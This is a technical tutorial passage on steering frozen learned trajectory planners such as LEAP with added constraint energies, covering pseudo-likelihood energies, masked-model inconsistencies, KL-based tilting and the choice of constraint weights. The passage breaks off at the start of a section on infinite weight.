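# Steering a Learned Trajectory Planner at Test Time with Constraint Energies

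## Learned planners, energies and constraints added after training

A trajectory planner is a program that chooses a whole sequence of actions before an agent takes the first one. Robots, spacecraft and game-playing agents need such planners when a move that looks good now can lead to a dead end later. A plan, or trajectory, consists of the chosen actions and the predicted states the agent will pass through. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a position on a grid or the angles of a robot arm's joints. Many recent planners are neural networks that learn from recordings of good behaviour. Constraint energies are a way to make such a network follow a rule that its training never covered, without changing the network. The designer writes a second score that is high for plans that break the rule, adds it to the score the network already gives each plan, and searches for plans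 with a low total.

### Learning to plan from demonstrations

*Planning with Sequence Models through Iterative Energy Minimization* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced a planner of this kind, called LEAP. It was tested mainly in BabyAI, a suite of small grid worlds where an agent receives an instruction such as "go to the blue box". The network learned from 500 optimal routes per world, which a planning program supplied. At test time it planned the next 5 to 15 actions from the agent's current situation. The agent carried out the whole plan in BabyAI, but in Atari games, where the scene can change unexpectedly, it carried out only the first action before planning again.

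Those 500 routes are demonstrations, and the network trains on them offline, which means it learns from a fixed recording and never tries an action itself. *VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training method for robots. Each record pairs the robot's observation and instruction with the actions an expert took. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the expert's actions more probable given the observation and instruction. The weights then stay fixed, and the trained network is the base planner.

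The weakness of this method is that the network learns only what experts did in the places where they did it. If every demonstration crosses the same patch of floor, the network learns crossing it as part of good behaviour, and the data don't show what to do if the floor gives way.

### Rules that arrive late

Chen and colleagues give the example of a grid cell that becomes dangerous at test time. *Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (Du, Lin and Mordatch, 2019) tested an earlier energy-based planner by placing a large obstacle, absent in training, between a particle and its goal on a flat map. The planner, which searched over sequences of positions, scored −61.94, and a rival that searched over actions scored −81.24. The score is a sum of negative distances to the goal, so closer to zero is better. Liu and colleagues describe a robot that reliably places an object at the centre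 of a table but hesitates, collides or misses when the target is near the edge. Road closures raise the same problem. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. A rule added after training can also be an extra goal. Chen and colleagues had one planner that could cross mazes and another that could pick up objects in a single room, and they wanted an object picked up in a maze.

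In a toy example, an agent takes two steps across a floor, each moving it one row forward and one column to the left (L) or right (R). The base planner, trained on a clear floor, gives each of the four plans (LL, LR, RL and RR) probability 1/4. A lava pit then opens two rows straight ahead of the start. LL passes it on the left and RR on the right, but LR and RL both end in it. A first step to the left is safe only if the second step also goes left, so the rule against entering the pit applies to whole plans rather than single actions.

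### Retraining, rejecting, or adding a term

The designer could retrain the network on fresh demonstrations recorded around the pit. The network's own probabilities would then move to LL and RR, and planning would take no more computation than before. The tutorial *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning as a way of doing the search during training instead of repeating it for every new input. This seems worthwhile for a rule that will hold for years, but not for a pit that may be gone tomorrow.

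Retraining is even less attractive when a task combines several conditions. Suppose a task has five conditions and each can take four values. A single model of the whole task needs training data for enough of the 1,024 combinations, whereas twenty separate components, one for each value of each condition, can cover them all if their energies add up correctly. In *Spacecraft Rendezvous Trajectory Generation with Modular Constraints via Diffusion Model Composition*, Storey-Matsutani and Linares (2026) built a planner for one spacecraft approaching another with this problem in mind. They write that a change in the constraints typically forces retraining in many earlier learned planners. Liu and colleagues add that retraining makes the network relearn a skill it already has. That objection holds only to the extent that the demonstrations contain the skill; a network trained without detours may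 well need some new data.

Rejection is the simplest alternative. The base planner proposes plans, a checker discards those that break the rule, and the agent uses one that passes. The designer only needs to supply a yes-or-no test, and the accepted plans exactly follow the base planner's distribution restricted to permitted plans. The drawback is that many plans may be discarded. The expected number of draws is one divided by the fraction of plans that pass, which is two for the single pit. If a longer route ran past ten such pits, and each plan had an independent one-half chance of avoiding each pit, only one plan in 1,024 would pass on average.

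People often draw a fixed number of candidates and keep the best. The robot in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) draws five at a time and runs at 15 control steps per second, because the geometric check takes under a millisecond. The computation needed to generate candidates grows in proportion to their number. Five is plenty when most candidates are acceptable, but if only one in ten is, all five fail about 59% of the time. *RoboIRS* (2026) compares this kind of re-ranking with a method that steers a frozen network while it generates an action. Re-ranking took 1,075 milliseconds on average, roughly eight times as long as the other methods. It did better on 7 of 15 tasks, by an average of 9.7 percentage points, and did worse on the other 8, by an average of 22.7.

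Adding a term to the planner's objective makes the rule part of the search, so an unfinished plan can already move away from the lava. Chen and colleagues contrast this with rejection sampling, which they accept would also work with other planners. The overview of methods in *PPGuide* (2026) instead groups filtering with guidance, since both leave the network's weights unchanged, and puts retraining in a separate category. The third approach has drawbacks too, because a planner that keeps its terms separate has to search at every decision. Dai and Du also warn that a sum of energies is harder to search than its individual terms, because the plans that do well on every term can occupy a small region far from the plans that score best on any single term.

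### Energy, probability and temperature

An energy is a number that a function assigns to each plan, low for plans that are good by some standard. The term comes from physics, where a system in contact with its warm surroundings is more likely to be in any given low-energy state than in any given high-energy one. The Boltzmann distribution, which dates from 1868, turns energies into probabilities:

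$$p(\tau) = \frac{\exp(-E(\tau)/T)}{Z}$$

Here $\tau$ is a plan, $E(\tau)$ is its energy and $T$ is the temperature. The partition function $Z$ is the sum of $\exp(-E(\tau)/T)$ over all possible plans, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. When $T = 1$, the usual shorthand is $p(\tau) \propto \exp(-E(\tau))$.

$Z$ is usually out of reach. Even a 15-action plan in a grid world with three moves (turn left, turn right, go forward) is one of more than 14 million. Fortunately a comparison of two plans does not need it, because $Z$ cancels:

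$$\frac{p(\tau_1)}{p(\tau_2)} = \exp\left(-\frac{E(\tau_1) - E(\tau_2)}{T}\right)$$

Only differences in energy matter, so adding the same constant to every plan's energy doesn't change the plans' probabilities. At temperature 1, a plan is about 2.7 times as probable as one whose energy is one unit higher. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that factor to about 7.4, which concentrates probability on the lowest-energy plans, while raising it to 2 reduces the factor to about 1.6 and spreads probability more evenly.

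The formula also runs backwards. Given a planner that assigns probabilities, $-\log p(\tau)$ is an energy for it. In the lava example all four plans have probability 1/4, so all four have energy $\log 4$, or about 1.39, and since a constant makes no difference one may as well call it zero. (LEAP's network predicts one hidden action at a time and gives no probability for a whole plan, so Chen and colleagues add up the single-action terms into a substitute, the pseudo-likelihood energy.)

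A planner can use an energy in two ways. It can minimise, looking for the single plan with the lowest energy. Or it can sample, drawing plans at random with their Boltzmann probabilities, so that low-energy plans come up more often than high-energy ones. The two methods agree in the limit as the temperature goes to zero. At ordinary temperatures they can differ a great deal, because sampling also depends on how many plans there are at each energy. Suppose one excellent plan has energy 0 and a thousand mediocre plans have energy 5. At temperature 1, each mediocre plan is about 148 times less probable than the excellent one, but there are so many of them that a sampler returns a mediocre plan about 87% of the time.

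Sampling can produce a variety of plans. When Du and colleagues sampled plans for a simulated two-jointed arm, some swung clockwise to the goal and others counter-clockwise, which is useful if one direction turns out to be blocked. Minimising places fewer requirements on the energy, which needs a lowest value but need not correspond to a valid probability distribution.

Papers do not always distinguish between minimising an energy and sampling from the distribution it defines. Chen and colleagues define the plan they want as the minimiser, but search for it by Gibbs sampling, which redraws one action or a few at a time given all the others. The resulting plan tends to have low energy but is not guaranteed to have the lowest.

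### The combined objective

With a late rule, the quantity to keep low is the combined energy:

$$E(\tau) = E_\theta(\tau) + \lambda E_c(\tau)$$

$E_\theta$ is the learned energy, which is the base planner's score, and $\theta$ is the network's weights, which stay fixed after training. $E_c$ is the constraint energy, which is zero or low for permitted plans and high for forbidden ones. $\lambda$ is the constraint weight, and a larger value penalizes violations more heavily. Chen and colleagues write the sum without a weight and make the constraint energy high for any plan that uses the dangerous cell, so the size of their penalty already includes $\lambda$.

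Adding energies amounts to multiplying probabilities, since $\exp(-E_\theta - \lambda E_c) = \exp(-E_\theta)\exp(-\lambda E_c)$. A very bad score on either term can therefore make a plan improbable, even if it scores well on the other. Each further rule adds a term with its own weight. Dai and Du write the whole planning problem this way, with terms for the dynamics, the demonstrators' behavior, costs along the way and the goal, and a separate energy for each obstacle. An extra task can be added as the learned energy of a second planner, though Chen and colleagues assume for this that the two tasks are independent.

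The weight $\lambda$ is needed because the terms come in different units. A learned energy is a sum of log-probabilities, whereas a constraint energy might count lava cells or measure centimetres of intrusion into a forbidden zone. Dai and Du point out that even energies trained separately on similar data share no common scale, so someone has to choose the weights at test time, and the demonstrations don't determine what $\lambda$ should be.

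### From actions to states

The rule "stay out of that cell" is about states, but LEAP's plans are lists of actions. To check whether "forward, left, forward" enters the lava, $E_c(\tau)$ needs a transition model, a function $f$ that gives the next state from the current state and action, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, applied once for each step of the plan. LEAP's network does not contain one that the designer can consult, because while planning it fills every future state in its input with a copy of the current state. The designer therefore has to supply a separate predictor, which can be the rules of movement on a grid but must be a simulator or a learned model for a robot.

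Other planners include the states in the plan. Du and colleagues search over states directly, so they can test each planned position against an obstacle, but they need an inverse model to work out which action leads from one state to the next. Storey-Matsutani and Linares use a diffusion planner, which turns random noise into a trajectory in many small steps. It outputs a table that gives, for each of 50 points in time, 13 numbers for the spacecraft's state and 6 for the forces and torques on it. They compute the obstacle energy directly from the positions in that table. Whatever the design, a constraint energy depends on predicted states, so it won't penalize a plan that ends in the lava if the model predicts that the agent will be somewhere else.

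In the two-step agent's transition model, L subtracts one from the column number and R adds one. The agent starts in column 0, which is also the pit. The constraint energy is 1 for a plan that ends in the pit and 0 for any other plan.

| Plan | Final column | Base probability | Learned energy | Constraint energy | Combined energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | −2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LR | 0 (lava) | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | λ |
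| RL | 0 (lava) | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | λ |
| RR | +2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any positive $\lambda$, the plans LL and RR have the lowest combined energy, so a perfect minimiser returns one of them. A sampler can still return LR or RL, with a probability that depends on $\lambda$.

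## How a masked sequence model turns demonstrations into an energy

LEAP's network is a masked sequence model, which means it learns by predicting hidden parts of a sequence. Each training example is a stretch of an optimal route, made up of states and actions. Chen and colleagues hide one action at random, and the network has to predict it from the instruction, the agent's observations and the actions before and after it. The network is a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models. In BabyAI, every position in the sequence can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones. This suits planning, because whether a left turn at step 3 was a good idea often depends on what happens at step 8.

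Training lowers the average, over demonstrations and hidden positions, of

$$-\log p_\theta(a_t \mid a_{-t}, c)$$

Here $a_t$ is the hidden action, $a_{-t}$ is all the other actions in the plan, and $c$ is the context (the instruction and the agent's observations so far). The quantity is near zero when the network gives the demonstrator's action a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If 90% of the demonstrations with the same context and surrounding actions turn left at the gap, the average is lowest when the network gives "left" a probability of 0.9.

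To score a whole plan of $T$ actions, Chen and colleagues hide each action in turn and add up the results:

$$E_\theta(\tau) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid a_{-t}, c)$$

This is the pseudo-likelihood energy, and computing it takes one pass through the network per action. It comes from work on language, where *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) rated sentences by the same sum, without the minus sign, using networks such as BERT that had been trained to predict hidden words. Rescoring a speech recogniser's output this way cut its word errors by 30% on one standard test set and 18% on another.

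Suppose the network gives the actions of the plan "forward, left, forward" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the other two. The energy is −log(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.43. If a right turn replaces the left turn and the probabilities fall to 0.5, 0.05 and 0.4, the energy rises to about 4.6. The turn itself accounts for 3.0 of that, and the rest comes from the two forward steps, which are less probable around a right turn.

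The training loss has no term for reaching the goal. A low energy means that a plan resembles the demonstrations, which is a reason to follow it only if the demonstrations are good. Chen and colleagues therefore assume near-optimal demonstrations. Their Atari recordings, however, varied a lot in quality because they came from an agent that was still learning to play. For those games, they also gave the network the sum of future rewards as an input so that it could distinguish good play from bad. With this input, LEAP's score rose from 182 to 379 in Breakout but fell from 41 to 20 in Qbert.

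As an alternative, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to output an energy directly, with a target of zero for optimal routes and higher values for randomised ones, depending on how random they were. With the best of three search methods for each, the masked model reached the goal in 62.5% of trials and the classifier in 25%.

### An energy for transitions between states

Du and colleagues had taken a different route four years earlier. Their network assigns an energy $E_\theta(s_t, s_{t+1})$ to a pair of successive states, and the energy of a plan is the sum over its pairs. Training is contrastive, which means that it compares real examples with the model's own inventions. It minimises

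$$\mathbb{E}_{x^+ \sim p_D}\left[E_\theta(x^+)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x^- \sim p_\theta}\left[E_\theta(x^-)\right]$$

where $x^+$ is a transition from the recorded data and $x^-$ is one sampled from the distribution that the current energy defines. Each update lowers the energy of real transitions and raises the energy of transitions that the model wrongly favours. Without the second term the network could simply lower the energy of everything. The two terms balance once the model's samples look like the data.

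The drawback is that training constantly requires fresh samples from the model, and Chen and colleagues describe the method as difficult to train. Masked training avoids this sampling because the network chooses among only a handful of actions at one position and can compute a normalised probability for each.

The two energies also measure different things. Du and colleagues trained some of their models on 100,000 transitions from random movement, so a low energy means only that a transition is physically possible. An extra term, the squared distance between the plan's last state and the goal, directs the plan toward the goal. LEAP's energy also reflects the task, because its network takes the instruction as input and is trained on the behavior of agents carrying it out. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026) still plans over states, generating a sequence of them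 in a grid world and using a learned inverse model to infer the actions.

In some experiments, Du and colleagues trained the energy while the agent moved around. The agent followed each plan until reality diverged from the prediction, and the rest of the plan was not used for training. Energies in places the agent had never been near were therefore arbitrary, and they drifted as training went on. At one stage an unexplored corner of the maze had a low energy, so the agent went there. This helps exploration, but it is a concern for a planner that has to stay safe, since a low energy may only mean that training never covered the place. Masked training doesn't remove this problem, because its loss doesn't directly constrain the network's predictions far from any demonstration.

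### Does a low energy mean a good plan?

Chen and colleagues checked this in a BabyAI room of 7 by 7 cells with five obstacles. They took an optimal route, replaced a percentage of its actions with random ones, and tracked the energy of each version during training. As intended, the energy of the optimal route fell and the energies of the corrupted routes rose.

This is a fairly easy test because a random action usually clashes with its neighbours, which is what masked training teaches a network to detect. The test doesn't cover wrong plans whose actions fit together, such as an orderly route to the wrong place.

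For Atari, Chen and colleagues plotted the energy of training trajectories against their reward. In Breakout and Pong, trajectories with more reward had lower energy. In Qbert and Seaquest the relation was "not obvious", which they take as a sign that the model was not well trained. Those are also the two games in which LEAP scored badly, so the check seems to detect something that matters for planning. But it used trajectories from the training set, so it gives little evidence about the new plans a search would find.

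For Atari, Chen and colleagues found that the network did better when each position could draw only on earlier ones. If every action is predicted from its past alone, the terms sum to the ordinary negative log-probability of the whole sequence, by the chain rule. The Atari plots are therefore weak evidence about the two-sided energy that LEAP uses in BabyAI.

### Why the energy need not equal −log p

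The chain rule no longer applies when predictions are two-sided. In the two-step lava example, all four plans are equally common, so each action has probability 1/2 given the other, and every plan has energy 2 log 2, or log 4. This equals −log p, but only because the two steps are independent.

Now suppose that 80% of the demonstrations go LL, 20% go RR, and none mixes the two. Each step then determines the other, so the conditional probabilities in both plans are all 1. Since log 1 = 0, both plans have energy 0, whereas the true value of −log p is 0.22 for LL and 1.61 for RR. Converting the energies back into probabilities gives 50% each, and would still do so if only one demonstration in a thousand went RR.

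This may be harmless when both routes are good. It is more harmful if the 20% came from a demonstrator who kept making the same mistake, because the mistake then scores as well under the energy as the correct route does.

The same thing happens with real language models. In *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, Kauf and Ivanova (2023) looked at rare words that BERT splits into pieces, such as "souvenir", which becomes "so", "uven" and "ir". Even when the word is surprising in its sentence, each piece is easy to guess from the other two, so the word gets far too good a score. When scoring each piece, they therefore also hide the later pieces of the word, which restores something like the chain rule within it.

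The problem can occur even when every plan has nonzero probability. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (Torroba Hennigen and Kim, 2023) gives an example in which one combination of two symbols has probability 97% and the other three have 1% each. The example is written below as two-step plans.

| Plan | True probability | −log p | Pseudo-likelihood energy | Probability implied by that energy |
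|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 97% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 79.0% |
| LR | 1% | 4.61 | 5.28 | 0.4% |
| RL | 1% | 4.61 | 5.28 | 0.4% |
| RR | 1% | 4.61 | 1.39 | 20.2% |

RR is as rare as LR, but the energy makes it about fifty times as probable. Once the agent has gone right, the probability that it goes right again is one half. The energy includes that probability twice but leaves out the low probability of going right in the first place.

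We can recover the right answer from the conditional probabilities in this table by changing one action at a time. Going from LL to RL divides the probability by 97, and going from RL to RR leaves it unchanged, so RR is 97 times less probable than LL. *DELA* (2026), which concerns language models, uses this argument to show that the conditionals determine the whole distribution when every sequence has positive probability. The argument fails for the 80/20 demonstrations because every path from LL to RR passes through a plan that never occurs.

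LEAP's training hides only one action. Hiding both would have revealed the 80/20 split, because the network would have had to predict the first action without seeing the second. *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling* (2024) analyses training that hides several positions together, and finds that the amount of data this training needs is closely related to how fast one can sample from the model.

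Torroba Hennigen and Kim measured this distortion for pairs of neighbouring words in BERT. Their measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model's prediction leaves open, so lower is better. On one set of sentences, multiplying the conditionals gave a perplexity of 126 per word, while a joint distribution fitted to agree with the conditionals as closely as possible gave 22. Fitting such a distribution is only practical for two words at a time, so it can't readily replace the energy of a 15-action plan.

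### Predictions that fit no distribution at all

So far the conditional probabilities have come from an actual distribution over plans, but those predicted by a trained network may not be consistent with any such distribution. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks Behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) gives a minimal example with two symbols, which carries over directly to two-step plans. Suppose that, given the second step, the network predicts that the first step matches it with probability 0.99. Suppose also that, given the first step, the network predicts that the second is L or R with probability 1/2 each, whatever the first step was.

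Each prediction is reasonable on its own, but they can't both be true, because if the second step helps predict the first, the first must also help predict the second. Under the second prediction, LL is as probable as LR, and RL is as probable as RR, so the ratio of LL to RL must equal the ratio of LR to RR. Under the first prediction, one of those ratios is 99 and the other is 1/99.

Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain by counting why there is room for such contradictions. With $V$ possible actions and $L$ steps there are $V^L$ plans, and their probabilities must add up to one, so a distribution over plans has $V^L - 1$ free numbers. A masked model predicts each of $L$ positions in each of $V^{L-1}$ surroundings, with $V - 1$ free numbers every time. That makes

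$$L\,(V^L - V^{L-1})$$

in total. For the two-step agent it is 4 numbers where 3 would do. For a five-step plan with three moves it is 810 where 242 would do. A left-to-right model has exactly as many as it needs, so it can't contradict itself in this way.

Having too many numbers makes contradictions possible but not inevitable. A network that matched the demonstrations' conditionals perfectly would be consistent, since those all come from one distribution. But real networks learn from limited data, and masked training has no term that ties one prediction to another. *Diffusion-free Score Matching for Exact Conditional Sampling* (2026) notes that a masked diffusion model also has no guarantee of consistency, and so treats it as a heuristic baseline.

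Masked language models are inconsistent. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing two words in a sentence, one after the other, in both possible orders. The changes in log-probability should add up to the same total in either order. In Goyal and colleagues' example, the totals differ by 9.2. The average difference in five masked language models was between 0.64 and 0.80, or a factor of about two in probability. In GPT-2, which works from left to right, it was zero. Young and colleagues found discrepancies of about 0.8 in two versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, using 7,431 sets of word pairs.

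None of these measurements involved a planner. LEAP's contradictions may be smaller because it chooses among three to six actions rather than tens of thousands of word pieces, and because it learns from a planning program whose routes are very regular. But it has only 500 routes per world to learn from, which could make the contradictions larger.

As a sum of logarithms, the energy is still a valid score for comparing plans even if its terms are inconsistent with each other, and $\exp(-E_\theta)$ divided by its total over all plans is a valid distribution. But that distribution's conditionals generally differ from the network's predictions, which matters for a search like LEAP's that draws actions from those predictions.

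### Low energy from repeated actions

A more practical worry is that some useless plans have very low energy. Suppose the network gives "forward" a probability of 0.95 whenever the neighbouring actions are also "forward". Ten steps forward then have an energy of about 0.5. A route with eight steps forward at the same probability and two turns at 0.5 each has an energy of about 1.8. Where a wall forces a turn, the network should give "forward" a low probability. But LEAP's network isn't given future states, so it has to infer the agent's position at that point from the actions alone. In an unfamiliar maze it may well get this wrong, in which case the plan that runs straight into the wall keeps its low energy.

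Language models have the same weakness. Goyal and colleagues found that strings of full stops had very low energy. GPT-2 also rated these strings as highly probable, so two-sided prediction can't be the whole explanation. Sana and colleagues built 200 sequences of 100 tokens, each containing 90 exclamation marks. In all 200, resampling a random token tended to add more exclamation marks. When Goyal and colleagues used their energies for translation, searching more aggressively for low values produced lower energies but worse translations.

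Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) report the problem in planning in *GenPlan*. GenPlan is an alternative to LEAP that starts from a fully masked or random sequence and gradually replaces its entries, generating goals and states along with the actions. They also tried a diffusion model that followed the gradient of an energy in the direction of fastest decrease. It tended to settle on plans that had low energy but made no progress, repeating whatever action was most common in the demonstrations, typically "forward".

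They compared several methods on three BabyAI tasks: reaching an object in a maze of nine rooms, fetching a key to get through a locked door, and opening doors in a given order. The two LEAP rows come from their main experiments on the same tasks.

| Method | Maze | Key | Doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy model, best of a random batch | 29.2% | 2.8% | 26% |
| Energy model, cross-entropy method | 38.9% | 6.4% | 28.4% |
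| Diffusion model, imitation only | 25.2% | 0.8% | 29.2% |
| Diffusion model, energy gradients | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GenPlan | 62% | 17.6% | 35.2% |
| LEAP with goal positions | 49.2% | 0.4% | 36.4% |
| LEAP without goal positions | 44% | 0% | 11.2% |

(The cross-entropy method keeps the lowest-energy plans in a batch, alters them slightly and repeats.)

The row with 2%, 0% and 0% is for a diffusion model steered by energy gradients, not for LEAP. LEAP redraws actions from the network's predictions instead of following energy gradients, and it succeeded 44% to 49% of the time in the same maze. The combination of diffusion model and energy gradients fails badly on these tasks, but we can't tell from this row whether the energy or the search was to blame. The energy can hardly be worthless in general, since the cross-entropy method, which also looks for low energy, did better than picking from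 a random batch on all three tasks.

Karthikeyan and Pant also criticise LEAP itself for often getting stuck moving forward or turning on the spot. In GenPlan, they address this by penalising the network during training if its predictions become too certain. They added the same penalty to LEAP and compared it with LEAP without goal positions on five tasks that were harder than the training ones. The version with the penalty did better on four and worse on one, and the average rose from 34.8% to 37.9%. This suggests that overconfidence is part of the problem, but probably a small part.

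Repetitive plans are a particular problem for test-time constraints. An agent that turns on the spot never enters the lava, so the lava constraint assigns its plan the lowest possible energy. If the learned energy is also low, the combined energy doesn't penalize staying in place.

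## What adding a constraint energy does to the choice of plan

Let $p(\tau)$ be the distribution that the learned energy defines at temperature 1, so that $p(\tau) \propto \exp(-E_\theta(\tau))$. Adding a weighted constraint energy turns it into a new distribution $q$:

$$q(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\exp(-\lambda E_c(\tau))}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\exp(-\lambda E_c(\tau))$$

The constraint multiplies each plan's probability under the base planner by $\exp(-\lambda E_c(\tau))$, and dividing by $Z_\lambda$ makes the results add up to one. In the two-step lava example with $\lambda = 2$, the safe plans, LL and RR, stay at 0.25 before rescaling, while LR and RL shrink to about 0.034. After rescaling, LL and RR have probability 44% each, and LR and RL have 6% each.

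*BayesFP* (Sirigiri, Zhi and Ramos, 2026) interprets the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the base planner as the prior and the exponential factor as the likelihood that a plan meets the new requirements.

A permitted plan with zero constraint energy has a factor of 1, so the relative odds of any two such plans stay the same whatever the weight $\lambda$. Lakshminarayanan, Baumann and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control*. They also prove that the total probability of violating plans never rises with $\lambda$ and tends to zero as $\lambda$ grows. This follows because $Z_\lambda$ is the base probability of the permitted plans plus one term for each violating plan. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks only the violating terms, so the permitted share rises towards one. The only condition is that the base planner gives permitted plans some probability.

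Tilting the planner's distribution with a constraint energy is useful when the demonstrations contain many good routes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used a simulated robot arm whose 96 demonstrations covered 24 routes around a set of obstacles. When a new obstacle blocks some of the routes, the ideal tilted distribution keeps the variety among the remaining ones.

A constraint doesn't improve the plans it permits or change their relative probabilities. Suppose the base planner gives a 90% probability to a route through the lava, 2% to a detour, and 8% to turning on the spot. A very large weight on a constraint against lava removes the first route but leaves turning on the spot four times as likely as the detour, so the agent turns on the spot 80% of the time and takes the detour 20% of the time.

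For LEAP, the pseudo-likelihood energy defines $p$. Where demonstrators went LL 80% of the time and RR 20%, LEAP gives each a probability of 50%, and the constraint reweights this 50/50 split rather than the demonstrators' 80/20 split.

### The smallest departure from the base planner

There are many ways to make violations rarer, and the sum of energies picks out a particular one. The usual measure of how far a distribution $r$ departs from $p$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

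$$\mathrm{KL}(r\|p) = \sum_\tau r(\tau)\log\frac{r(\tau)}{p(\tau)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and infinite when $r$ uses a plan to which $p$ gives no probability. Suppose a designer wants a distribution with a low KL divergence from the base planner and also a low average constraint energy, and trades the two off with the weight $\lambda$. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\|p) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r[E_c] = \sum_\tau r(\tau)\log\frac{r(\tau)}{p(\tau)\exp(-\lambda E_c(\tau))} = \mathrm{KL}(r\|q) - \log Z_\lambda$$

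The last term doesn't depend on $r$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the minimum is at $r = q$.

Therefore, $q$ is at least as close to the base planner as any distribution with the same or lower average constraint energy. Any such distribution that was closer would have a total below the minimum.

Dai and Du derive the same result for rewards, with $\lambda$ multiplying the KL term, so a large $\lambda$ in their notation corresponds to a small constraint weight here. They also point out that when the added score is itself a learned model, staying close to the base limits how much the search can exploit the model's mistakes. If a hazard detector wrongly rates some bizarre manoeuvre as safe, a moderate weight leaves that manoeuvre improbable because no demonstrator tried it. A very large weight removes most of this protection.

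The derivation assumes that the planner can choose the whole trajectory, which is true only if actions determine states. Otherwise the trajectory also depends on chance, and Dai and Du warn that tilting makes lucky outcomes more probable in the plan than they are in the world. For example, a jump across the pit that fails half the time looks fine in the trajectories where it succeeds. The remedy is to let $r$ vary only in its actions and hold the true transition probabilities fixed.

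### How much weight a rule needs

When the constraint energy is 1 for every violating plan and 0 for every permitted one, all violating plans shrink by the same factor, and the odds of a violation shrink with them:

$$\frac{q(\text{violation})}{q(\text{permitted})} = e^{-\lambda}\,\frac{p(\text{violation})}{p(\text{permitted})}$$

At $\lambda = 5$ the factor is about 1/148. If 10% of the base planner's plans are safe, the odds of a violation fall from 9 to 0.061, so 5.7% of plans violate the constraint. If only 0.1% are safe, the odds fall from 999 to 6.7, and 87% of plans still violate it.

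| Safe share of base plans | Violations at λ = 2 | Violations at λ = 5 | Violations at λ = 10 | λ for 1% violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.9% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 4.6 |
| 10% | 54.9% | 5.7% | 0.04% | 6.8 |
| 1% | 93.1% | 40.0% | 0.4% | 9.2 |
| 0.1% | 99.3% | 87.1% | 4.3% | 11.5 |

The last column comes from solving for the weight. For a target violation rate $v$,

$$\lambda = \log\frac{p(\text{violation})}{p(\text{permitted})} + \log\frac{1-v}{v}$$

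When safe plans are rare, each further tenfold drop in their share requires about 2.3 more units of weight. This increase is small, but sampling from the resulting distribution gets harder. The share of safe plans also depends on the agent's situation and is usually unknown. A weight that is large enough in an open room may be far too small in a corridor with lava across most of it.

Many constraint energies are graded, so a plan that cuts across a corner of a forbidden region has lower energy than one that goes straight through. The odds of a violation are then multiplied by the average of $e^{-\lambda E_c}$ over the base planner's violating plans, and the violations that remain are mostly mild. Suppose half the violating plans intrude by 1 cm and half by 10 cm, with energy measured in centimetres and $\lambda = 1$. The 10 cm intrusions almost disappear, but the 1 cm intrusions keep 37%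 of their unnormalised weight, which may be acceptable near a cushion but not near a cliff.

With graded energies, the size of $\lambda$ can't be interpreted without its units. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured violations in metres. Their penalty formula gives an energy of 0.0105 to a plan that intrudes by 1 cm at one moment. Setting $\lambda$ to 10 lowers that plan's probability only slightly, multiplying it by 0.90, whereas setting $\lambda$ to 1,000 multiplies it by about 1/36,000.

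They therefore let the weight adjust itself. At every control step the planner draws four plans and checks them. If more than a quarter fail, the weight for the next step goes up, and if fewer fail it goes down:

$$\lambda_{\text{next}} = \lambda + 500\,(\text{fraction failing} - 0.25)$$

The weight starts at 10 and must stay between 0 and 10,000. In one of three obstacle layouts, it typically climbed to around 1,000 after the first failure and then fell again. Across the three layouts, the arm reached its goal without a violation in 82.7% of runs, compared with 64.7% when the weight stayed at 10 and 61.3% when the planner only checked plans without tilting. Given the units, the comparison with a fixed weight may mostly show that 10 was too small. But the designers didn't have to know the right weight in advance, which was the purpose of the rule.

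### Minimising has a threshold

A planner that looks for the single plan with the lowest combined energy depends on $\lambda$ in a different way. Let $\tau_s$ be the permitted plan with the lowest learned energy. A violating plan $\tau_v$ loses to it when

$$\lambda E_c(\tau_v) > E_\theta(\tau_s) - E_\theta(\tau_v)$$

The right-hand side is the energy gap, which is how much lower the base planner's energy is for the violating plan than for the compliant one. If the inequality holds for every violating plan, the plan with the lowest total energy satisfies the rule.

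Suppose the straight route through the lava has a learned energy of 0.5, the best detour has 4.5, and the constraint energy is 1 for entering lava. At $\lambda = 3$ the straight route totals 3.5, so the planner still chooses it. At $\lambda = 5$ it totals 5.5, so the planner takes the detour, as it does for any weight above 4, the gap between the two learned energies.

A finite weight that makes a perfect minimiser safe can still leave a sampler dangerous, even though both use the same energies. At $\lambda = 5$ the detour's combined energy is only 1 lower than the lava route's, so a sampler choosing between these two plans takes the lava route 27% of the time. With twenty equally good routes through the lava and still only one detour, it enters the lava 88% of the time.

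The gap can also grow with the length of the plan, because the learned energy is a sum over actions. If each unusual step of a detour adds 0.5, eight steps produce a gap of 4 and twenty produce a gap of 10. A flat penalty that is large enough for short plans may therefore be too small for long ones.

### Infinite weight

As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, $q$ becomes the base distribution restricted to permitted plans:

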